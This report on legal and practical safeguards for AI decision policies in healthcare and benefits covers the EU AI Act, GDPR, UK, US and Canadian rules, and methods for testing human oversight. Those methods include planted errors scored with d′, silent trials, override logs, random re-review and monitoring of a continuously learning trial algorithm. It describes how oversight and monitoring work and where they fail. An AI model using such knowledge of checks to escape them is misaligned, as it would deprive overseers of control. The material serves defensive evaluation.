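The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits and healthcare services. Annex I covers AI in products that need outside safety certification, such as most medical software that informs treatment. A policy that allocates home care would normally fall under Annex III, and a sepsis dosing adviser under Annex I. The "provider" is the organisation that develops a system, and the "deployer" is the one that uses it.

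| Duty | Who bears it | Annex III (benefits, services) | Annex I (medical devices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Provider | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services | From 2 December 2027 | No duty |
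| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployer | From 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect | No duty |
| Limit solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Organisation responsible for the data | Since May 2018 | Since May 2018 |

The high-risk duties will apply to systems already on the market only after a significant change in design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. New copies of an unchanged design are also exempt, so a private clinic could buy one after 2028 that is not subject to these duties. The amendment's explanation of the exemption does not settle whether retraining a learned policy counts as a significant change. A new reward function should surely count as one, because it can change the treatment patients receive.

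The AI Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged incomes by a hand-written rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, covers automated decisions of any kind that use personal data, including those made by rule-based software.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

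According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the amended text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
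- stop the system in a safe state

The last requirement matters most for sequential policies, since switching off an insulin pump is safe only if something else can take over. The Act requires a check by a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. It does not require one for a large dose of vasopressor, although junior doctors in the sepsis simulation often asked for a second check.

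According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could insist on a longer one. But if a policy reviews someone's care every year, an agency that keeps logs for only six months may delete the logs of the early decisions before the person notices a pattern.

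The extent of these duties for medical devices is not yet settled. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety laws already give equivalent protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, in those areas.

Article 4 already imposes a related duty on providers and deployers. From February 2025 they had to try to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support the development of that understanding, and they need not guarantee any particular level.

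### Who must counter automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes providers responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26, on deployers, does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division doesn't match the causes of the bias, because the provider controls the screen and the instructions while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. They therefore read the two articles together and conclude that deployers must also promote awareness, to the extent that deployers control the causes.

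*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presents human oversight as the deployer's task. That is difficult to reconcile with the wording of Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier's view that responsibility is shared is more convincing, because oversight can fail even with a well-designed screen if a hospital gives one doctor hundreds of recommendations a shift. But this is still an interpretation, and no court can settle it until the articles apply.

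A second disagreement is about how much the provider has to achieve. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that adding a warning to the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so measures against automation bias should reduce it. Evidence supports them, since a 20-hour course on AI did not protect doctors from errors deliberately inserted into ChatGPT's advice. But Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers who fear liability for automation bias may design systems that encourage people to reject good advice.

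Proving a breach would be hard. One wrongly approved dose does not show that the doctor trusted the machine too much, and often nobody knows what the right dose was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time of each decision. If a doctor had approved 40 doses in two minutes, an expert could easily conclude that the doctor had trusted the machine too much.

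They identify another gap in the classification rules. Providers can exempt some Annex III systems by declaring that these only support a human assessment, even though automation bias may make that support decisive. This matters less for policies that rank patients or claimants, because the Act does not allow the exemption for systems that profile individuals.

### When human involvement is meaningful

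Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

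An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone click "approve". Guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Australia's aged-care officials would fail this test for ongoing home support, because they are not allowed to change the tool's result.

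In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

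Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR. A hospital might appoint a trained doctor who is free to refuse any dose the software recommends, but if the doctor almost never does, the software may in effect be deciding. A high rate of agreement does not prove this by itself, because the advice may be good, as it may have been in the Chinese insulin trial.

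In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

The same Act now lets UK organisations make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds if they provide safeguards, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions by default. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information. It will cover most treatment policies but may not cover a benefits formula that uses only income and housing costs.

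### Clinicians and coverage decisions in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test these systems, assess their impact, train the operators, and provide suitable human oversight. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so someone harmed by a breach cannot normally sue under it.

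The rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans whose denials produced the appeal figures, are more specific. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. Since 2024, plans have also had to base these decisions on the patient's own circumstances, including medical history and the doctor's recommendations. Medicare's guidance allows plans to use an algorithm to assist with decisions, but they may not refuse care just because software predicts that similar patients would recover sooner. WISeR, the trial of AI in traditional Medicare, also requires a clinician to confirm refusals.

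Several states regulate other insurers in a similar way. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas goes further and bars companies that review claims from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent judgement. Arizona's rule comes closest to addressing automation bias, but an insurer could formally comply while giving the director only a minute per case.

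These state laws do not protect everyone, because federal law overrides most state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage and for employers that pay their staff's medical costs themselves. A Texan in a Medicare Advantage plan therefore depends on the federal rules.

The federal government may narrow the state laws further. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for national legislation to replace many of them. Congress could override state laws, though an executive order cannot. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) described Congress in May as still considering AI legislation. The clinician-review laws may be safer than most, because an older federal statute generally protects state insurance rules unless Congress specifically legislates about insurance.

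US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. A program that cites a published guideline may qualify. A learned sepsis policy would be less likely to, because a doctor cannot check an expected return that the policy's own model calculated. Software that controls a pump directly is not exempt. The rule sensibly encourages developers to make advice reviewable, but it also rewards them for claiming that an explanation is sufficient when doctors may not be able to use it to detect errors.

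### The right to contest a decision

Since 2018, Article 22(3) of the GDPR has required organisations that rely on a contract or consent to make solely automated decisions to provide human intervention and let people express their point of view and contest the decision. This duty does not directly cover decisions authorised by a specific law, which is how a benefits agency would usually justify automation. That law must contain its own suitable safeguards, so a claimant's rights depend partly on national legislation. The UK's new rules require similar safeguards for all significant automated decisions, and organisations must also tell people about the decisions they have made.

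The right to contest a decision is of little use without an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company might explain how different data would have changed the result.

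That is a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses that Huang and Grote describe. The court's ruling on trade secrets may help people more. It requires a company that wants to withhold information to submit it to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. In Idaho, by contrast, people could not use their own assessment booklets until a judge intervened, because the publisher wanted the booklets kept secret.

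The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions in which a person took part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, deployers of Annex III systems must explain, on request, the AI's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects someone. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR. That may underestimate Article 86, because most decisions about care involve an official or clinician and so may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

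Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to the reasons for a decision, but not to have it changed. An appeal also needs access to the data, a reviewer and a remedy, and Article 86 provides none of these. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A court could use that aim to require more detailed explanations, but it could not create an appeals body.

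It is also unclear whether Article 86 has any effect yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the start date as 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not change it. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system is high-risk until December 2027, while a claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the uses. The wording of Article 86 favours the claimant, who may never get to make the argument because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved is in Article 26, which will not apply for another year.

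The rules also leave a gap in private health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists risk assessment and pricing by health insurers as high-risk, but not the handling of claims. If a European insurer used AI to refuse payment for treatment, Article 86 would probably not apply, although the GDPR might. The Commission's examples could change, because its guidance on classification was still a draft in August, according to Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft.

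### How far the law reaches the objective

Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to document "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. For a learned policy, that should include the reward function and its weights. Providers write this document for regulators and do not have to show it to patients. Under the July amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain such documents through the regulator when they need them for their work. An equality body could therefore examine a reward function that the affected people cannot see. The duty to produce the document starts with the other high-risk duties in 2027 and 2028.

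According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the deployer must assess its use of the system before first use and update the assessment when circumstances change. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the risks of harm, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints. The deployer does not have to assess whether the policy pursues the right outcome. For example, a hospital could complete every item for a policy that rewards short stays without considering whether patients go home too early, unless it listed that as a risk.

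Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require deployers to consult anyone when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. *Recital 96*, which is non-binding, suggests only that they could involve representatives of affected groups. The duty to carry out an assessment covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a policy that is high-risk only because it is a medical device needs no such assessment, even though its reward function may set the trade-off between survival and side effects.

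The GDPR has a stronger provision that already applies. Before high-risk processing of personal data, an organisation must assess the effects on people and, "where appropriate", seek the views of those people or their representatives. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring stakeholder review. But the organisation decides when consultation is appropriate and can reject the advice it receives, as Amsterdam did in 2022 when its residents' council told it to stop.

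Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use automated systems, including those with hand-written rules, to make or support administrative decisions. Before launching a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The department answers questions about why it wants to automate and whether it has consulted people outside government. Its answers determine which of four impact levels the system receives. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. When a department refuses someone a benefit, it must explain the criteria it applied to their data and the ways to challenge the decision.

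An outsider could learn much more about an objective from these documents than from an unpublished EU file. But the directive does not require a department to publish its reward weights or accept changes that claimants propose. It also does not bind the provinces, which run most of Canada's healthcare.

| Instrument | What it requires about the objective | Who can change the objective |
|---|---|---|
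| AI Act, Annex IV | A record of what the system optimises | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The intended use and risks, without a review of the reward | Provider or deployer |
| GDPR impact assessment | The purpose, with consultation where appropriate | Organisation responsible for the data |
| Canada's directive | Published reasons for automating, and an explanation of the criteria | Federal department |
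| US memorandum M-25-21 | The intended purpose and expected benefit, with public feedback where appropriate | Federal agency |

None of these laws gives patients or claimants a vote or a veto. A regulator could intervene if the reward discriminated unlawfully. But if the reward merely gave too little weight to something patients value, such as living independently, they would have no direct way to change it under these laws.

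### A patient whom nobody calls

A learned policy can withhold help for months without making a decision that any of these laws clearly recognises. Suppose a European public health service uses a learned policy to choose which of its 10,000 patients with diabetes to phone, and its nurses can call 300 a week. One man gets no call for 26 weeks and then goes to hospital with an infected foot ulcer. The nurses could make 7,800 calls in that time, so at least 2,200 patients would have received none even if nobody was called twice. The lack of a call therefore does not prove a mistake, but he has good reason to ask how the policy ranked him.

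Under Article 22 of the GDPR, he would first have to show that not calling him was a decision with a significant effect. A single missed call probably isn't significant. Twenty-six might be, but the article refers to "a decision", and the health service could argue that it made 26 minor ones. He would have a better argument that the process was solely automated, because the nurses use their judgement only about patients on the list and nobody looks at those left off it.

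The GDPR also lets him request his data and, in many cases, object to the profiling. The request might reveal his weekly rankings if the service kept them. Objecting could leave him worse off, because a policy that is not allowed to use his data cannot select him for a call.

Whether the AI Act treats such a policy as high-risk depends on how the service describes it. The European Commission does not count a system as high-risk if it only identifies people who need preventive care and its output does not prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access. A ranking that allocates 300 calls among 10,000 people sets priorities. The service might reply that the calls are reminders and that anyone can still book an appointment, but this reply is weak if the nurses adjust treatment during the calls.

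| Rule | What triggers it | Would the missing calls trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | Doubtful for one week, arguable for 26 |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | A system that determines or prioritises access to an essential public service | Arguable, and not before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a high-risk system, and a request for an explanation | Only if the omission counts and he knows to ask |
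| US rules on coverage denials | Refusal or reduction of care | No, because nobody asked for a call |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency's AI is a principal basis for a significant decision | Possibly, if a veterans' hospital ran the programme |

On the most favourable reading, the GDPR would forbid the service from leaving the choice to software alone unless an exception applied. If one did, the patient could contest the result and ask for a person to review his case or, where a law authorised the policy, rely on that law's safeguards. Under the AI Act, the service would eventually have to tell him that the system exists and, if he asked, explain the decision. But he is unlikely to use these rights unless he knows that the policy has passed him over for half a year, and no rule clearly requires the service to tell him that. Lawmakers could fix this by treating a long series of omissions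 as one decision and requiring notice after a set number of weeks without contact. The right number would depend on the illness, since a month without a call matters more after heart surgery than in a programme of annual reminders.

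## How to test whether the safeguards work

An organisation can give people every legal right to review, override or contest a policy's decisions without knowing whether anyone catches the policy's mistakes. Zhao arranges the evidence for learned healthcare policies as a six-rung ladder. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones but do not replace them. The last column of the table below shows where each safeguard fits.

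| Rung | Question | Safeguard tested |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | Stakeholder review |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | None directly |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | None directly |
| Stress testing | Do the results survive plausible changes? | Stakeholder review, by varying the reward |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in real work? | Overrides |
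| Lifecycle | Does it still help after launch? | Overrides, and appeals if anyone adds them |

No rung of the ladder mentions appeals by patients. That may be reasonable for drug doses, which an appeal cannot undo, but a policy that allocates home care could reach the top rung without anyone testing its appeals process. Stakeholder review also counts as evidence in itself on the ladder, although a panel can meet without changing anything. Each safeguard therefore needs its own tests.

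### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presents an early example for the AI Clinician, the learned sepsis policy. The researchers used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, then used past records to count how often doctors had taken each hazardous action.

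| Hazard | Situation (pressures in mm Hg) | Times it arose | Doctors took the hazardous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 3% |
| No fluid | Blood pressure 55 or less, pressure in the central veins 5 or less | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid | Blood pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained, pressure in the central veins 15 or more | 9,409 | 37% |

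The AI Clinician took the hazardous action less often than doctors did in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row could be due to chance, since that situation arose only 661 times. Across all 984,269 data points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices and the AI Clinician made 20,079.

Stating hazards as numbers lets other doctors dispute them. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure, for example, and there is no agreed threshold for low pressure. Doctors most often left low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, so some of their "hazardous" choices may have been sensible. The counts of hazardous choices also come from the data used to train the policy, which may do worse with new patients.

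A safety case covers only the hazards somebody thought of. This one also examined the policy alone, so it cannot show whether a doctor would have stopped any of the 20,079 hazardous choices.

### Planted errors

To find out whether doctors stop unsafe recommendations, an assessor can mix some into a set of safe ones and record the response to each. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for signs of a problem and intervenes when the evidence seems strong enough. The standard score for such tasks is d′ ("d-prime"):

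d′ = z(share of unsafe recommendations stopped) − z(share of safe recommendations stopped)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means people stop safe and unsafe recommendations equally often. The doctors in the sepsis simulation stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe doses and 29 per cent of the safe ones. Those percentages convert to 0.95 and −0.55, so d′ is 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5.

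The score separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to refuse. On the usual assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, all of these doctors have a d′ of 1.5:

| Doctor's attitude | Safe doses stopped | Unsafe doses stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5% | 44% |
| As in the simulation | 29% | 83% |
| Suspicious | 50% | 93% |

A hospital that required doctors to catch 90 per cent of planted errors could meet its target by making the doctors more suspicious, without improving their judgement. It should report the percentage of planted errors they catch, the percentage of correct outputs they wrongly flag, and d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart.

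With 76 unsafe and 152 safe trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for d′ runs from about 1.1 to 1.9. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each doctor contributed six trials. Each doctor saw only two unsafe doses, too few for a useful individual score.

An assessor also cannot tell from a low score alone why monitoring failed. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, people notice it, and they interpret it correctly. An assessor could test each condition separately. For example, if doctors miss an overdose because the screen hides the previous dose, showing that dose should raise d′. If d′ does not rise, the doctors may need training instead.

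Planted errors can also test people during ordinary work. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends X-ray security screening as an example. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable times and immediately shows the operator whether they found or missed each one. A hospital that copied this would need software that cancels a planted wrong dose as soon as a doctor approves it. The doctor would also have to know that tests occur, which may itself make them more alert.

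A test in the first week could overstate how well doctors will catch errors after six months of good recommendations. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the advice later turned out to be wrong, those people were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

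For a sequential policy, some planted errors should build up over several steps. An assessor could create a simulated patient whose hourly fluid doses each look reasonable but add up to a dangerous volume, then record when the doctor intervenes.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software's recommendations are hidden from clinicians, as in the AI Clinician's "shadow mode". *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, reports that *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. Most of this evidence concerns predictions and diagnoses rather than sequential policies.

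*The silent trial* gives a good example of what these trials can detect. Researchers had built a model to predict which infants had a kidney swollen by a blockage. In the silent trial, when no infant's treatment depended on the model, its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The infants' ages had shifted, the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the images were in a new format. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

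There is no agreed way to run such a trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found wide variation in methods and no formal guidelines. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others did not report how the model performed in a clinic.

A silent trial cannot test an override, because the doctor sees no advice to reject. It can also miss practical faults. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, introduced a language-model adviser and ran it silently for a comparison group of clinicians. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), testing before the launch missed a fault that observers later found by watching clinicians at work. Many simultaneous requests had slowed the system so much that its advice arrived late.

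Silent trials have a further weakness for sequential policies. Once the doctor's action differs from the hidden recommendation, the patient's next state results from the doctor's choice. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, and each agreement is independent of the others, only 28 per cent of patients receive the treatment the policy recommends at all 12 of 12 decisions (0.9¹²). Reviewers can check whether each recommendation looks reasonable at the time, but the trial provides little evidence about what would happen to patients if doctors followed every recommendation.

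Even trials in which users see the AI's advice often omit results that matter for oversight. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed a small group of clinical evaluations, which reported a median of only 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items in a standard checklist. None reported whether errors came from the AI's recommendations, technical faults or users' mistakes.

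### Override logs

Once clinicians can see recommendations, the software can log each one and the clinician's response. The override rate is easy to calculate from this log, but it doesn't show whether clinicians are being vigilant or simply distrust the software. In a hypothetical example, two services each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
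| Unsafe recommendations stopped | 80 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Safe recommendations stopped | 40 of 900 | 108 of 900 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 67% | 10% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 0 |

Staff in service A catch most errors and rarely reject good advice. Staff in service B distrust the system and reject safe and unsafe recommendations equally often. A manager who saw only the 12 per cent rejection rate would think the two services were equally careful.

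A low override rate is just as ambiguous as a high one. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Doctors in the Chinese insulin trial adopted nearly every recommended dose. Neither result alone shows whether anyone was checking the recommendations.

Staff may also accept bad recommendations because they feel they have no choice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. The rules allowed advisers to change the result, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Zhao recommends recording how the software presented its advice, how long the staff member took to respond and whether they escalated the case. An agency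 should also ask staff, in confidence, whether they feel free to disagree.

A silent trial provides a baseline for the log. Suppose that doctors choose a different dose from the hidden recommendation 35 per cent of the time, but override only 5 per cent of recommendations once they can see them. The advice probably causes much of the difference. To find out whether its influence is good or bad, someone has to judge a sample of the decisions, including those in which doctors accepted the recommendation.

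### Random re-review

Re-reviewing a random sample of decisions can find mistakes that no official overrode and nobody appealed. Based on the 2024 appeals in Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent, and a random sample could greatly narrow that range. If reviewers had examined 400 random unappealed denials and found 32 wrong, or 8 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 5 to 11 per cent. Adding these errors to the successful appeals would put the overall share of wrong denials between 14 and 19 per cent.

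That calculation assumes the reviewers are right. Suppose 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, but reviewers also mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the correct ones. They would report an error rate of about 7 per cent, and most of the decisions they counted as errors would be correct. Two people should therefore judge each case without seeing the other's answer or the original result, and a third should settle disagreements.

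The EDPS recommends more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. An agency that does this has to weight the results by the number of cases in each group to estimate its overall error rate. Suppose it reviews 200 of 1,000 complex cases and finds 20 per cent wrong, and 200 of 9,000 simple cases and finds 4 per cent wrong. The error rate is 12 per cent across the 400 reviewed cases, but an estimated 5.6 per cent across all 10,000.

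For sequential policies, reviewers should sample people and read each person's whole history. A sample of separate decisions might include only one of ten 3 per cent cuts to a woman's care, and that cut would look harmless on its own. The sample should also include people for whom the policy took no action, such as mothers whom an outreach programme never called.

As the EDPS points out, this kind of review happens after a decision has taken effect and doesn't directly benefit people outside the sample. It measures how many mistakes remain but corrects only a few of them.

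### Tracing a stakeholder's request

To test a stakeholder review, an assessor can follow each request to see whether it changed the policy's behaviour. Zhao asks for this kind of traceability, from a stakeholder's statement to a reward term or constraint and then to what the policy does, but does not report a test of it. The AI Clinician's safety case comes close, although the concern came from experts and published research rather than patients:

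1. **Concern.** Doctors should not leave very low blood pressure untreated.
2. **Definition.** The team specified a pressure below 55, no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour. It defined the other three hazards in the same way.
3. **Reward.** The team subtracted 30 points for each hazardous action, a penalty it found by trial and error.
4. **Behaviour.** The retrained policy made 18,929 hazardous choices, 5.7 per cent fewer than the original. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often.

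The evidence is weakest for the last link, between the requested penalty and the change in the policy. The team trained the new version with a different algorithm from the original AI Clinician's, so the penalty may not explain the whole change. A better test would train both versions with the same algorithm, vary only the penalty and repeat the training from several random starting points.

The trace also shows that more than nine in ten of the hazardous choices remained after the request, because the team used a penalty instead of a constraint.

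The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90. Festor and colleagues describe the new value as only slightly lower, but the two scores are not comparable because they are based on different rewards.

A trace can fail at any stage. In Amsterdam, the residents' council's objection to discrimination changed the inputs of the welfare risk score but did not remove all the bias. An agency could publish how many requests reached each stage. If a panel made 20 requests and the agency accepted 12, put 9 into the reward and could show a change in behaviour for 5, outsiders would know which stages to ask about. Even when a trace succeeds, judging whether the request was wise requires evidence about what happened to patients.

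### Monitoring a policy that keeps learning

Some policies change during a trial, so the results of a test at the start may not apply a month later. Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, used such a policy in a trial with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm chose whether to send each participant a prompt, and every Sunday it updated its policy using everyone's data.

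The researchers wanted to avoid improvised changes, which would have made the trial hard to replicate. They therefore wrote three fallback rules in advance:

- If a phone cannot get a new schedule of prompts, it uses the last one it received. Each schedule covers 70 days.
- If the software cannot create a schedule properly, it sends each prompt with a probability of 50 per cent.
- If data are missing or malformed, the software stores them but does not learn from them.

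All three proved necessary.

| Failure | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server was down for two days in November 2023 | 23 | Last schedule |
| The server was down for two days in January 2024 | 24 | Last schedule |
| The software could not read its database on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | Random prompts |
| App data were unavailable for six days, and later for two | 1 each time | No learning from those data |

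These rules suit toothbrushing prompts, where a random choice does little harm. A hospital could not choose vasopressor doses at random, so it would have to fall back on a doctor or an established protocol.

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) report in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that staff also checked every day whether anyone was receiving too many or too few prompts. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) sorts problems by severity. Red problems harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green ones need recording for later analysis.

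The system worked well for the failures its designers expected but missed others. Staff noticed that only a few participants had prompts scheduled, and found that another part of the software had sent blank schedules to some phones. The team fixed this the next business day but classed it as green, even though a blank schedule meant no prompts. An engineering fault also made the data from seven participants unusable. In MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults, the team removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm's list, so some people received prompts chosen for somebody else. The team fixed the fault within a day and classed it as yellow. That seems too low, because a similar mistake in a drug trial could give one patient another's dose.

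Monitoring can confirm that the software runs as intended, but the researchers needed another test to find out whether it had learned anything. They simulated the trial 500 times, assuming that prompts had no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm appeared to have learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and has not opened the app the day before. A similar pattern for mornings, among people who had received more prompts, was probably due to chance. Without this check, the team might have relied on that pattern when designing the next version.

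### Auditing compliance

An auditor can ask whether a safeguard exists or whether it works, and the two questions need different evidence.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder review | Minutes of a meeting | Requests traced to changes in behaviour |
| Override | A button and a trained official | Planted errors caught, and good advice left alone |
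| Appeal | A form and a deadline | Errors left among unappealed decisions, and days until a remedy |

Spatola argues that US policy debates focus on whether safeguards exist. The debates cover whether an agency disclosed a system, completed an assessment and allowed a person to intervene, but not whether that person is in a position to examine the result properly. Gaube and colleagues apply a stricter standard and judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

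Recent official assessments only partly meet that standard. The Australian Ombudsman's 2026 report on the aged-care tool examined procedures but not how many people had received the wrong funding. The US Medicare agency's 2026 letters to the companies in its prior-authorisation trial did not establish how many refusals were wrong.

It is still worth checking whether a safeguard exists. Even without knowing the error rate, the Ombudsman could find that assessors had no override. But confirming that an override exists doesn't show how well people use it.

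Public bodies can measure results, as the US health department's inspector general did by having experts re-review Medicare Advantage denials. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. According to EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An audit of training records and job descriptions would probably not have found this.

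Neither of the two assessments from 2026 measured the share of wrong decisions, but two cases are far too few to show how often public bodies measure it. Cost is a poor reason to leave it out, because if two people each spend an hour on each of 400 randomly chosen files, the review takes 800 hours, or about half a year's work for one person.
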